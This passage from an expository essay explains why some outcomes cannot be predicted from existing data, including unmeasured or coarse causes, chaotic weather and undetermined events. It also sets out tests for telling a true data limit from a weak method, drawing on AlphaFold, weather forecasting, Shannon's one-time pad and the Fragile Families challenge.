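Sometimes nobody measured the cause. Interviewers never recorded Lola's neighbour, and the Dutch register has no data on people's intentions. An unmeasured cause can still leave traces in the existing data, as Neptune did in the orbit of Uranus, and a better reasoner might find them. If there are no traces, someone has to collect new data.

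Sometimes people measured the cause too coarsely. An answer chosen from four options carries at most two bits of information, too little to distinguish Hennessey's mother from the other mothers whose children felt "not very close" to them. Weather records are also too coarse. Combining many measurements can recover some of the missing detail, but not detail that affected none of them.

Sometimes nothing had yet determined the event when the data were collected. If Bella's father died of a disease he already had when she was nine, the cause was merely unmeasured, and a doctor could in principle have found it. If he died in a road accident when she was fifteen, no survey at nine could have recorded the cause, because the events that led to the accident hadn't happened yet. A forecaster could only have given a probability and updated it as time passed.

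This distinction is less clear for the weather. According to the equations, the state of the atmosphere today determines next month's storms, so we can't predict them because our measurements are too coarse. But if Lorenz was right, no achievable precision would be enough, and in practice next month's storms are as unpredictable as the accident.

### Telling a limit from a poor method

A failed attempt can't show that the answer is missing from the data, because a poor method can fail even when the answer is there. Researchers made slow progress on protein shapes for two decades before AlphaFold 2 worked them out from existing records. Some early weather researchers hoped to forecast by finding a past day that closely resembled today and copying what happened next. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that this would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Neural networks trained on about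 forty years of records now match or beat the best physical models on many measures. The estimate applied only to copying similar days, but people could easily have mistaken it for a limit on the data.

Better evidence comes from tests that would give different results in the two cases:

- Hide a known pattern in the data and check whether the method finds it. If it doesn't, its other failures mean little.
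- Train the method on more and more cases. If accuracy is still rising, there is more to learn. If it has levelled off for several very different methods, the record itself is a likelier cause.
- Add a new measurement. If errors fall sharply, as they did with the question about wanting children, the old record lacked something.

An analyst can sometimes calculate the limit of what can be learned from data. Shannon did so for the one-time pad, where every message of the right length is equally consistent with the ciphertext. Meteorologists run a good model twice from starting states too similar for instruments to tell apart, and see when the forecasts diverge. No method could forecast beyond that point from those measurements, provided small differences grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere. The dispute over AI models is partly about whether that condition holds.

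For children, the equivalent would be pairs with identical records. Half the average squared difference between their outcomes equals the irreducible error. If that average were 0.6 for grades, the irreducible error would be 0.3, and if the variance of all children's grades were 0.5, no method could score above 1 − 0.3/0.5, or 0.4. But with 12,942 variables there are no identical pairs, and matching children on only a few variables gives a limit only for predictions made from those few. The best entry scored 0.19 on grades, so the Fragile Families data contain enough information to reach that score, but nobody knows how much higher a better reasoner could get.
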